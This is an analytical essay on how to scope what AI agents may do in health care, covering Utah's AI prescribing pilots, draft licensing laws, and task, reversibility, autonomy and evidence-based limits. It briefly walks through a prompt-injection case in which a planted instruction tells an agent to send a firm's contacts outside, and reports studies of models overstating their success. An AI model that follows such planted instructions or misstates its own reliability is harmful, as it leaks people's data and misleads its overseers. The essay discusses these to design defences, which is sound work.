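Utah's second refill agreement, with Legion Health, covers only maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety. According to a Utah Department of Commerce briefing, the AI may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines and must hand over any patient who is pregnant or shows signs of mania or suicidal thoughts. Physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98 percent of the first 250 cases, which allows at most four disagreements, and then in more than 99 percent of the next 1,000.

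These thresholds are very demanding if physicians often disagree. If two psychiatrists would agree on 95 percent of such requests, one of them would have less than a 1 percent chance of passing the first stage if the other judged. Legion can probably pass only if its AI keeps to cases that nearly all doctors would decide the same way. That may be good for a first licence, but it would leave harder cases untested.

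By October 2026, Utah had extended AI prescribing beyond refills. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that Nolla Health's AI may write first prescriptions for acne. Patients pay from $4.99 a month. The AI assesses photographs of the patient's face and answers to set questions, then chooses from treatments that the company's clinicians have approved in advance. It may prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin. Software must block or refer patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

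Reports also differ on how this pilot is supervised. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician approving each prescription for the first 100 patients, then daily reviews for the next 500. The state says two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time and never miss one of its mandatory exclusions. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations in earlier use.

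An AI that writes a first prescription has to make a diagnosis, the task that most worried Idaho's doctors when pharmacists began to prescribe. Utah's approach resembles Idaho's early rules, since acne is visible and a mistake with a cream is unlikely to do serious harm. The remaining danger is that a rash may look like acne but be something else. The two physicians are more useful against this danger than the agreement rate is, because a model could miss a rare disease every time and still agree with doctors in 96 percent of cases.

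Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that the AI may count as a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The office replies that its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority.

### Licensing the system instead of the task

Utah's officials do not call these agreements licences. Each covers one company, one product and one set of tasks, and the state can end it at any time. About 40 more proposals are waiting, so negotiating separately for every task could become slow.

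Eric Bressman and colleagues argued for a true licence in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025. The FDA approves a device for a stated use, which suits software that measures one thing on a scan but not a model that can attempt almost any clinical task. They therefore suggested borrowing from how states license clinicians. Under a proposal from the University of Pennsylvania, where Bressman works, the system would pass examinations and then work under supervision before practising more independently, as a medical graduate does. Utah's slides for the medical board include a similar option, with a "digital residency" that the state would monitor.

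The supervised period is more valuable than the examination, because developers can train a model on examination questions. But unlike a human resident, the model would have to repeat at least part of its digital residency after each update, because the update changes it.

The most detailed draft law is the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). The institute, a think tank founded by the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale, wrote it as a model for state legislators. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), through which conservative legislators and businesses share draft bills, has its own version. Cicero's text would create a new kind of health care provider, a company licensed to run clinical AI services. Its licence would belong to one of three classes:

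- **Class A** is for services that the state regulates as medical practice, without relying on FDA clearance.
- **Class B** is for services that the FDA has already cleared as devices.
- **Class C** is for therapy, coaching and monitoring that do not involve a diagnosis.

Each licence would also carry an autonomy level. L1 covers advice about critical or urgent conditions, L2 covers actions under a clinician who can intervene, and L3 covers actions without human supervision. Whether a service needs a licence depends on its autonomy and on the patient's condition. An AI that only advises on diabetes would be exempt, though its owner could still seek an L0 licence, for instance to get paid by insurers. An AI that treats any condition without supervision would need L3. Systems licensed at L2 or L3 could prescribe any drug within their approved scope except controlled substances.

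A weakness of the condition tiers is that they depend on how the patient appears at the time, not on the eventual diagnosis. This is fair to a provider who acted reasonably, but it puts a throat cancer that resembles a sore throat in the non-critical tier. The AI may be the only one assessing the patient, so the tier protects her only if the AI detects when a case is more serious than it looks. For much the same reason, Leng kept physician assistants away from patients whom no doctor had assessed.

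Cicero's bill would also give regulators 30 days to ask for missing information and then 90 days to decide, or 120 if the application needs a full ethics review. If they missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence for up to 90 days, once it swore that it met the minimum requirements. These deadlines would prevent officials from blocking a service by ignoring it, but an overworked agency could let an unexamined service treat patients. The Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board counted four staff members in Utah's AI office. If that office's 40 proposals had all arrived at once under the 90-day deadline, each person would have had about nine days per application.

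Every new licence would be provisional, normally for two years, and the company would have to match or beat human benchmarks to obtain a full one. During the provisional period, regulators could limit where the service operates, how many patients it sees and which diseases it treats. The company would also have to keep a record of each version of its system for two years. This requirement excludes parts the company cannot access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model, so auditors could lack the most important component.

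Even with a state licence, an AI system might not be allowed to prescribe. Federal law requires a prescription to come from a practitioner licensed by law, and it isn't clear that software can be one. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would allow an AI system to qualify if a state had authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the system. The bill leaves the states and the FDA to decide which conditions the system could treat, which drugs it could prescribe and how it would be supervised.

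| Scheme | Domain | Conditions | Drugs | Autonomy | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic pilot | Many specialties | Long-term and stable | About 190, renewals only | Widens in three phases | Online, Utah residents |
| Legion pilot | Psychiatry | Such as depression and anxiety | Maintenance drugs, renewals only | Widens in three phases | Online, Utah |
| Nolla pilot | Dermatology | Acne that is not severe, in adults | Skin treatments only | Widens in three stages | Online, Utah |
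| Cicero's model act | Any clinical practice | Tiers by urgency | No controlled substances | Levels L0 to L3 | Regulators may restrict it at first |
| Healthy Technology Act | Prescribing | Left to others | Those a state authorises | Left to others | State by state |

The pilots rely on short lists of drugs or conditions. The two bills are closer to a professional licence and leave most of the narrower limits to regulators.

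### Safety or market protection?

The AMA wants physicians to stay in charge. It prefers the term "augmented intelligence", meaning tools that assist a doctor. Its chief executive, John Whyte, responded to the Doctronic pilot by warning that AI without physicians' input poses serious risks to patients. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the Utah board in June 2026 to oppose any prescription renewal that a physician does not review at the time. It argued that a refill request can be when someone notices that a patient is getting worse.

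Cicero replies that incumbents are protecting their market, as North Carolina's dentists did. Its bill says that regulation should protect public health "rather than the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions". Any general rule restricting what licensed AI may do would need written evidence of a risk to patients and a two-thirds vote of a nine-member board, which is six votes. Only four members would be practising clinicians, too few to pass a restriction alone, and any four members could block one.

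Doctors do have money at stake, because some renewals require a paid visit. The AMA also campaigns against wider scope for nurses and pharmacists, so it would probably take a similar position on any new competitor. Cicero's side has interests too, since Lonsdale's firm invests in health technology and the institute advertises the bill as giving investors "the certainty they need". These motives are a reason to look for evidence, but neither side has much.

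The main factual dispute is whether doctors reassess patients at each refill. The Utah board wrote that safety depends on this reassessment. The AI office believes that clinicians often work through a queue of requests with little attention to each, though it admits that precise national data are scarce. If the office is right, an AI that asks every patient about side effects may be more thorough than the process it replaces. It could still do worse where a clinician would have seen an alarming test result in the record.

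A randomised trial could compare renewals by the AI with renewals by doctors, but this pilot is too small. Suppose 1 percent of patients whose doctors handle the renewal are admitted to hospital within three months, and the AI raises that to 1.5 percent. A trial would need about 7,700 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, by the calculation used earlier for pharmacists. Doctronic received only 2,317 requests in nine months. Until better data exist, the outcome depends largely on who has the burden of proof. The Utah board would make the company show that unsupervised renewals are safe, while Cicero would make regulators show that they are dangerous.

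### Chatbots that pose as doctors, and bans on AI therapy

Most chatbots that answer medical questions have no agreement with any state. Pennsylvania took action over one that posed as a doctor, a kind of enforcement that protects the professional title. Similarly, a 2025 California law, AB 489, bars AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. A developer can comply by changing how the chatbot describes itself, even if its advice about chest pain stays the same. Utah's pilots instead limit what the AI may do, and patients learn that they are dealing with AI.

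Some states have banned AI from providing mental health care. According to the Kansas board, Nevada's AB 406 of 2025 forbids AI systems to provide mental or behavioural health care or to claim that they can, with fines of up to $15,000. It allows human therapists to use AI only for administrative work, and they must check what it produces. Illinois passed a comparable law that year, with fines of up to $10,000. Utah instead regulates mental health chatbots, requiring them to disclose that they are AI and restricting the sale of users' data.

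These bans are the closest thing in current law to a boundary drawn purely by domain, and they share the difficulty of recognising when a conversation has crossed it. Illinois exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. A user who tells a general-purpose chatbot that he can't stop panicking might receive a breathing exercise, which is self-help, and then questions about his childhood, which begin to look like treatment. The developer would have to tell the two apart within a single conversation, without refusing to help someone in distress.

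## What could permissions be scoped by instead?

The main alternatives to domain are the individual task, the type of action, the degree of autonomy, the operating conditions and the current evidence about the system. Laws that forbid AI therapy set a limit by domain, which leaves developers to detect when a conversation becomes treatment. A clinic could avoid much of that difficulty by limiting something software can check more easily, such as which patient's record the agent may open.

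### One task at a time

Auth0's *Intent, Not Just Permissions*, from a company that sells login and permission software, describes an agent with access to a calendar, email, a chat program and a customer database. A user asks it to schedule a meeting with the design team, but an attacker has added an instruction to send all the company's contacts to an outside address. The agent's standing permissions allow both. Auth0 would give it permissions for the meeting alone:

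1. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the request and picks the tools it needs, in this case only the one that creates calendar events.
2. The system gives the task a number and records who asked for it, which agent will do it and which tool the agent may use.
3. It checks these records before each action, and so refuses to export the contacts.
4. It deletes the records when the task ends.

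For the clinic's agent, a task might be renewing one woman's blood-pressure tablets, which involves one record, one drug and one pharmacy. Silverlock suggests rule templates that an owner approves once and each run fills in, so the number of rules grows with the kinds of task, not the number of patients.

The first step, translating words into permissions, is the weak one. "Schedule a meeting" might or might not include booking a room, and Auth0 calls this translation an unsolved problem. An attacker's instruction can also mislead the model that picks the tools, and tasks change along the way. If the woman writes back that she has felt dizzy since Tuesday, a permission to renew her tablets doesn't cover a reply about dizziness. The clinic can make the agent stop and ask, which interrupts a lot of legitimate work, or grant more at the start, which restores the excess access it was trying to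 remove.

Something other than the agent should also decide when a task permission ends. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents to work on tasks for a set time. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 percent of the requested time in 63 percent of its runs, but Fable 5.1 did so in only 4 percent and ran over in 41 percent.

### Actions that can be undone

A second approach gives agents more freedom where mistakes are easy to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes:

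| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act alone |
| R1 | A saved copy that the agent can restore before any outsider sees the change | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A known further step at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
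| R4 | Nothing can reverse or make up for it | Never act alone |

Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate delivery of information to outsiders in R4, since deleting a message doesn't make its reader forget it. On a strict reading, the clinic's agent could prepare its prescriptions, emails and claims but couldn't send any of them without approval. That would be cautious, but it would save the clinic little time and treat a reminder to collect tablets as strictly as the prescription itself. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that reversibility doesn't measure how serious a mistake is.

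An undo command can also erase later work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, a colleague then changed a different paragraph, and restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. Suppose the clinic's agent wrongly marks a drug as discontinued and a nurse then adds an allergy to the same record. Restoring the morning's copy would correct the drug but delete the allergy. A method that compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit preserved the colleague's work, but a person had to resolve the conflict when both edits were on the same line.

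The classes are open to dispute too. Sufi rated 148 software tools, and his ratings matched the project's draft labels for only 75. Most of the rest were stricter than the draft. He had approved most of his ratings in batches from an AI model's suggestions, so the mismatch doesn't show which label was right, but the clinic's software would need a single class for each tool.

A harmless action can become risky because of what the agent did before it. Waghmare and Sufi applied several rules to records of 2,158 runs by an older Claude model. Asking for approval whenever the agent changed something would have caught 18 of 29 attacks. A rule that also restricted outgoing traffic once the agent had read data would have caught all 29, with nine more approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. All 11 extra catches depend on counting a visit to a web page as a possible leak. Silverlock proposes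 a similar rule, under which an agent that reads protected data can't communicate with the outside until someone authorises a new task. After opening the woman's record, the clinic's agent might be able to write only to her, her pharmacy and her insurer.

Both rules would still have produced about 1.6 approval requests per harmless run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people who keep approving requests may be tired or in a hurry rather than more trusting. Its participants cared whether they could reverse an action and whether it fitted the task they had in mind, so these two limits at least match how some users already think.

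### How much the agent does alone

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design choice, because even a capable agent can be required to wait for a person. It proposes certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. An outside body would issue each certificate for a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and environment, so a new model would presumably need a new certificate.

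Regulators would first have to agree on the levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales. One runs from a system that performs a single automated task to one that performs every task without oversight. Another describes the relationship between the person and the AI, with "collaborator" at level three. Two vendors could both sell a "level three" agent and mean different things by it.

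A limit on autonomy also does not restrict the content of the work. If a nurse has to approve every step, she is the only safeguard against a wrong dose, a misdirected email and a false claim. If the agent prepares 200 renewals a day and gets 1 percent of them wrong, she has to find the two bad ones every day, with little reason to expect the next one she checks to be bad.

### Operating conditions

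Makers of automated cars restrict their driving systems to certain conditions, such as particular types of road, weather and times of day. SAE International, an engineering society, calls the conditions a system is designed for its *operational design domain*. ("Domain" here does not mean a profession.) When Mercedes-Benz began to sell its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, the system could take over only on suitable stretches of motorway, in heavy traffic and at up to 60 km/h.

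The clinic could write such conditions for renewals. The patient would have to be an adult who is not pregnant and has taken the same dose for a year. They would also need a recent kidney test and a recent blood-pressure reading within a set range. Everyone else would go to a nurse. Australian pharmacists work similarly when they check a woman for warning signs before treating a bladder infection.

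However, a car can measure its own speed, while the agent has to rely on records and what patients tell it. If the conditions depend on five facts, each is correct in 98 percent of records, and errors are independent, about one patient in ten (1 − 0.98⁵) will have at least one wrong fact.

Knowing which conditions to write is also hard. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), every model tested failed on the same 42.1 percent of questions about cancer care. The limit of these models' competence therefore lay within oncology, and nobody had identified it in advance. The study suggests training a separate classifier to predict which cases the models can handle, and sending the rest to a clinician. The classifier would, in effect, learn the operating conditions from data.

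The right conditions also depend on how the agent is overseen. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as cars, banking and defence for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. They propose that trustworthiness depends on how well an agent's authority fits the checks around it, so authority that one organisation can safely grant may be reckless in another. They leave testing this hypothesis to later quantitative work.

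### Authority that depends on current evidence

A test result can be perfectly genuine and no longer relevant. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, builds a permission system on that distinction. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ)

are both true, where *X*ₜ is the present state of the agent and its surroundings. If the clinic's agent passed a test on adults in March, the report is valid until it expires, but it isn't applicable to children or to a version of the model that the developer released in June.

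The system works out which claims the evidence that counts can support, such as "renews blood-pressure drugs correctly for adults". A policy then converts those claims into authority, up to a ceiling that the person responsible has set. Each change of authority advances a counter, which Shajari calls the *authority epoch*. Every approved action carries the epoch in which the system approved it, and a gateway rejects any action from an earlier epoch.

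Shajari tested this in a trading program connected to a simulated broker. The ceiling was $30,000 per order, and in familiar market conditions the policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. The test then switched the market to an unfamiliar state without changing the model, instructions or tools. The agent lost access to live trading, its maximum order fell to $1,000, and its autonomy dropped from level A3 to A1, where it could only propose simulated orders for someone else to release. It regained its authority when familiar conditions returned. In another test, the system approved an order before such a change, and the gateway stopped it before it reached the broker. Changing the dashboard's colour theme did not affect the agent's authority, as intended.

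This shows only that the software follows its own rules. Shajari told the system that the market had become unfamiliar, whereas in real trading somebody would have to notice. Shajari also didn't measure whether the tighter limits reduced losses. The limits depend on the policy as much as on the evidence. Given the same facts, a more tolerant policy still let the agent trade live, with a $5,000 maximum. Shajari claims only that the prototype works in one domain.

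This would appeal to the clinic because an update would automatically restrict the agent to preparing drafts until it passed a new test. But the system reacts only to changes that somebody has listed as relevant. If nobody had listed a new format for laboratory results, the agent would keep its full authority while misreading the results.

### The renewal agent under each limit

| Limit | Permits | Blocks | Misses |
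|---|---|---|---|
| Domain (pharmacy) | This renewal and all other pharmacy work | Legal or tax advice, and perhaps the insurance claim | A renewal for the wrong patient |
| Single task | Her renewal, email and claim | Use of any other patient's record | A wrong dose in her own prescription |
| Reversibility | Reading her record and preparing drafts | Sending anything without approval | A bad draft that a nurse approves |
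| Autonomy (nurse approves) | Any step the nurse accepts | Any step the nurse rejects | Errors the nurse overlooks |
| Operating conditions | Renewals for stable adults with recent tests | Renewals when a test is overdue | A pregnancy that isn't in the record |
| Current evidence | Whatever recent, relevant tests support | Acting alone after an untested update | A change nobody listed as relevant |

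The pharmacy licence is the least precise of these limits. It would let the agent renew the wrong patient's drugs, which a task permission would prevent, and it would not change after an update. But only the licence directly restricts which subjects the agent may discuss, so it would bar the agent from discussing a tenant's eviction, for example.

### Could a standard of care govern an agent?

Idaho lets pharmacists judge for themselves whether an act fits their training and matches what a prudent peer would do. An agent under such a rule would have to recognise for itself when a case was beyond its competence.

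Medical tests suggest that many models are poor at this. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 250 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and told five models that they could decline to answer. The models still picked a wrong option 55 to 81 percent of the time. Telling them to be cautious cut the average from about 70 to 48 percent.

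The same models did better when the danger was obvious. In simulated conversations where important facts were missing, they answered too soon in 5 to 36 percent of urgent cases but in 73 to 96 percent of cases that seemed harmless. A message about feeling dizzy since Tuesday could seem harmless. The exact figures may not hold today, because newer models have replaced all five and other language models did much of the scoring.

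Agents tend to overestimate their chances of success on longer tasks as well. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, and that several became more so as they worked through a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent that had finished its work estimated its chance of success at 77 percent, but its actual success rate was 22 percent. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work made their estimates more realistic, though still too high.

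*LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of 18 models underestimated their own accuracy, on average, across 20 subjects ranging from anatomy to econometrics. Claude Opus 4.7 underestimated its accuracy by 22.5 points, yet in Handler's test it was the model most likely to pick an answer when none was correct. A model can therefore underestimate its overall accuracy and still fail to recognize that a particular question has no good answer, and a standard of care depends on recognizing this.

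Yin and colleagues also checked whether a record of accuracy by subject helps predict later answers. Such a record beat a single overall average in only two of six set-ups, and the models' own estimates by subject beat it in one. This is weak evidence against using domains as a guide to competence, because each record rested on only four questions per subject. With so few questions, an accuracy of 90 percent has a standard error of 15 points, so noise could easily have hidden real differences between subjects.

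There is some evidence that models can usefully judge what they are able to do. In *Search2Skill* (2026), four Qwen models looked for outside help 27 to 36 points more often on science questions they went on to get wrong than on those they got right. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small models to make this kind of judgement better. Before answering a question, the model had to choose whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. The team determined the right choice by having the model attempt each question five times. They scored the choices with macro F1, which averages how accurately the model identifies the questions it can solve and those it can't, with 1 as a perfect score.

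| Training of Qwen3-4B | Mathematics: score | Mathematics: ability kept | Science: score | Science: ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% | 0.42 | 100% |
| Imitating the right choices | 0.41 | 13% | 0.31 | 21% |
| Imitating choices with a teacher's reasons | 0.64 | 96% | 0.64 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% | 0.64 | 102% |

Reinforcement learning improved the model's judgement without harming its ability to solve problems, but training it to imitate choices alone ruined that ability. On a separate set of mathematics problems, the trained model attempted 91 percent of the easiest and 6 percent of the hardest.

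The model's skill at self-assessment carried over only partly to other domains. Before any training, it attempted all 722 programming problems but solved only 68 percent. Training on science raised its self-assessment score on programming from 0.41 to 0.63. But training on mathematics raised its science score only to 0.51, compared with 0.64 when it was trained on science. A regulator would therefore need to test self-assessment in each field where the agent works.

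The definition of "can solve" also matters. For mathematics, Yang and colleagues counted a question as solvable if any of the five attempts succeeded. A model with a 20 percent chance of being right on each attempt would meet that standard on about 67 percent of questions (1 − 0.8⁵). That may be good enough for choosing which model should try a puzzle, but it is too low a standard for letting a model prescribe medication.

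*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state at each step how likely its whole attempt was to succeed. In a simulated household, the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 42 points to below 12. The model mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such an agent might decline an unusual renewal at the start but not notice that it had misread the record in an ordinary one.

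Others may judge a model better than it judges itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models saw their own past results and predicted how they would behave on new questions. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour, compared with 0.28 for predictions by a different model that saw the same results. Both figures are low, but the comparison favours the approach used in hospitals, where colleagues examine a surgeon's record before granting privileges.

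A standard of care could instead apply to the company behind the agent. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" based on whether the developer had built in certain features, including checks on the user's constraints and logs that can be used to reconstruct what happened. A court could apply this standard without determining what the agent knew about itself. However, it would work more like a list of required safeguards than like Idaho's test, because it leaves out the case-by-case judgement that lets a pharmacist adapt to new evidence. It would also mostly apply after somebody has been hurt.

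### The institutional case for domains

A domain licence could be worth having even if an agent's competence doesn't follow professional boundaries, because it would settle which regulator oversees the agent, which duties apply to its work and whom a patient can complain to.

The professions already have expert regulators. A pharmacy board, for example, can tell a bad prescription from an unusual one and has the legal power to investigate. But many of an agent's faults have little to do with drugs, and a pharmacist may not know why an agent fills in the wrong boxes on a website or copies another agent's cheating. A profession may also use its board against competitors, as North Carolina's dentists did. The best reply is that a new AI regulator would also have to hire pharmacists to judge whether a prescription renewal was harmful. Regulators with each kind of expertise can share the work,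 as they do in Utah's pilots. The board might still favor its own profession, though active state supervision can reduce that risk.

Domains also come with duties. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes how American lawyers' existing duties apply to AI. A lawyer must understand the technology well enough to use it competently, and must make sure that assistants who aren't lawyers meet professional standards. If an agent invents a precedent and the lawyer files it, the lawyer is responsible under these existing rules.

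That works only while a professional is responsible for the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which focuses on Australia, points out that many statutes place the duty on a registered human being, and that an organisation can provide the service only through that person. An agent acting alone is neither a registered person nor an organisation working through one. The paper proposes amending the statutes to recognise a "registered AI". Legislators could also require a named professional, though the named prescribers in Utah's agreement with Doctronic illustrate how that requirement can become a formality.

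Liability by domain could also discourage the best-resourced developers from building specialized agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that agency law expects more care from an agent with special skills. If courts held a purpose-built legal agent to a higher standard than a general chatbot, those developers might leave the work to weaker companies. Courts could avoid this by basing the standard on how a system is used, not how it was designed, so that any system that drafts someone's will has to meet the same standard.

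The third reason is that test data come sorted by domain. Hospitals record readmissions, courts record outcomes, and experts write test cases about their own work. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found that agents dealing with patients passed on clinical safety in 56 to 99 percent of conversations, depending on the agent. These tests may partly measure something general, since the paper attributes many failures to how an agent gathers information and confirms actions, and an accounting agent needs to do both. But it takes clinical knowledge to see that a reply to a suicidal patient has left out the crisis line. Each field also has to decide which mistakes it can't accept, even if one underlying ability drives the scores.

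Finally, domains are easier to explain than the alternatives, because people roughly know what a pharmacist does. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that most systems express permissions in developers' units, such as tools and their arguments. A patient who wants to complain about her tablets can find a pharmacy board more easily than she can interpret an R4 action from epoch 41. But people's knowledge of domains is unreliable. In England many patients mistook physician associates for doctors, and few people could say where information about housing becomes legal advice. Patients may also assume that an agent with a pharmacy licence has a pharmacist's judgement. Familiarity is therefore a good reason to label agents by domain, but a weaker reason to have software enforce domain limits.

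### A licence with narrower permissions inside it

The clinic doesn't have to choose a single limit. Silverlock would calculate an agent's permissions as an overlap:

permissions = task template ∩ authority of the person who starts the task ∩ rules of whoever owns the data.

A receptionist who starts a prescription renewal could not give the agent a power to prescribe that she doesn't have. A domain licence would add one more set of permissions that the agent's actions must fall within.

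In practice, a pharmacy board might license the agent to renew long-term medicines. The clinic would then grant it something like the privileges a hospital grants its doctors, limited to blood-pressure drugs and to patients who meet the operating conditions. A nurse's request would give the agent access to one patient's record for a few minutes, and the current evidence would determine whether it could send the renewal or only draft it.

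*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) writes a comparable scheme as a formula. An agent may take action *a* in situation *s* only if

*a* ∈ Π and domain(*s*) ⊆ Σ,

and if the action also satisfies every safety condition and regulation on file. Π is the set of permitted actions and Σ the set of domains in which the agent may work. Greater autonomy requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. The second condition applies the strictest rule for mixed requests, so an agent with Σ = {medicine} could not write the discharge plan for the man with the broken hip. A hospital that adopted the formula would have to widen Σ or bring in a second agent or adviser.

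Extra layers protect less than you might expect from their number, because they can all miss the same problem, just as two AI models can. If the crucial fact is missing from the patient's record in 2 percent of dangerous renewals, and every check relies on that record, at least that 2 percent will get through. A phone call to the patient might catch some of them, but another check of the same record would barely help.

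Each layer of permissions also adds wrong refusals, and a delay can harm a patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets on Friday. The domain layer would rarely be what blocks a renewal, because a permission for one drug and one patient is already far narrower than one covering all of pharmacy. The domain layer would matter mainly for the agent's free-text replies and, after a mistake, for determining which board should investigate.
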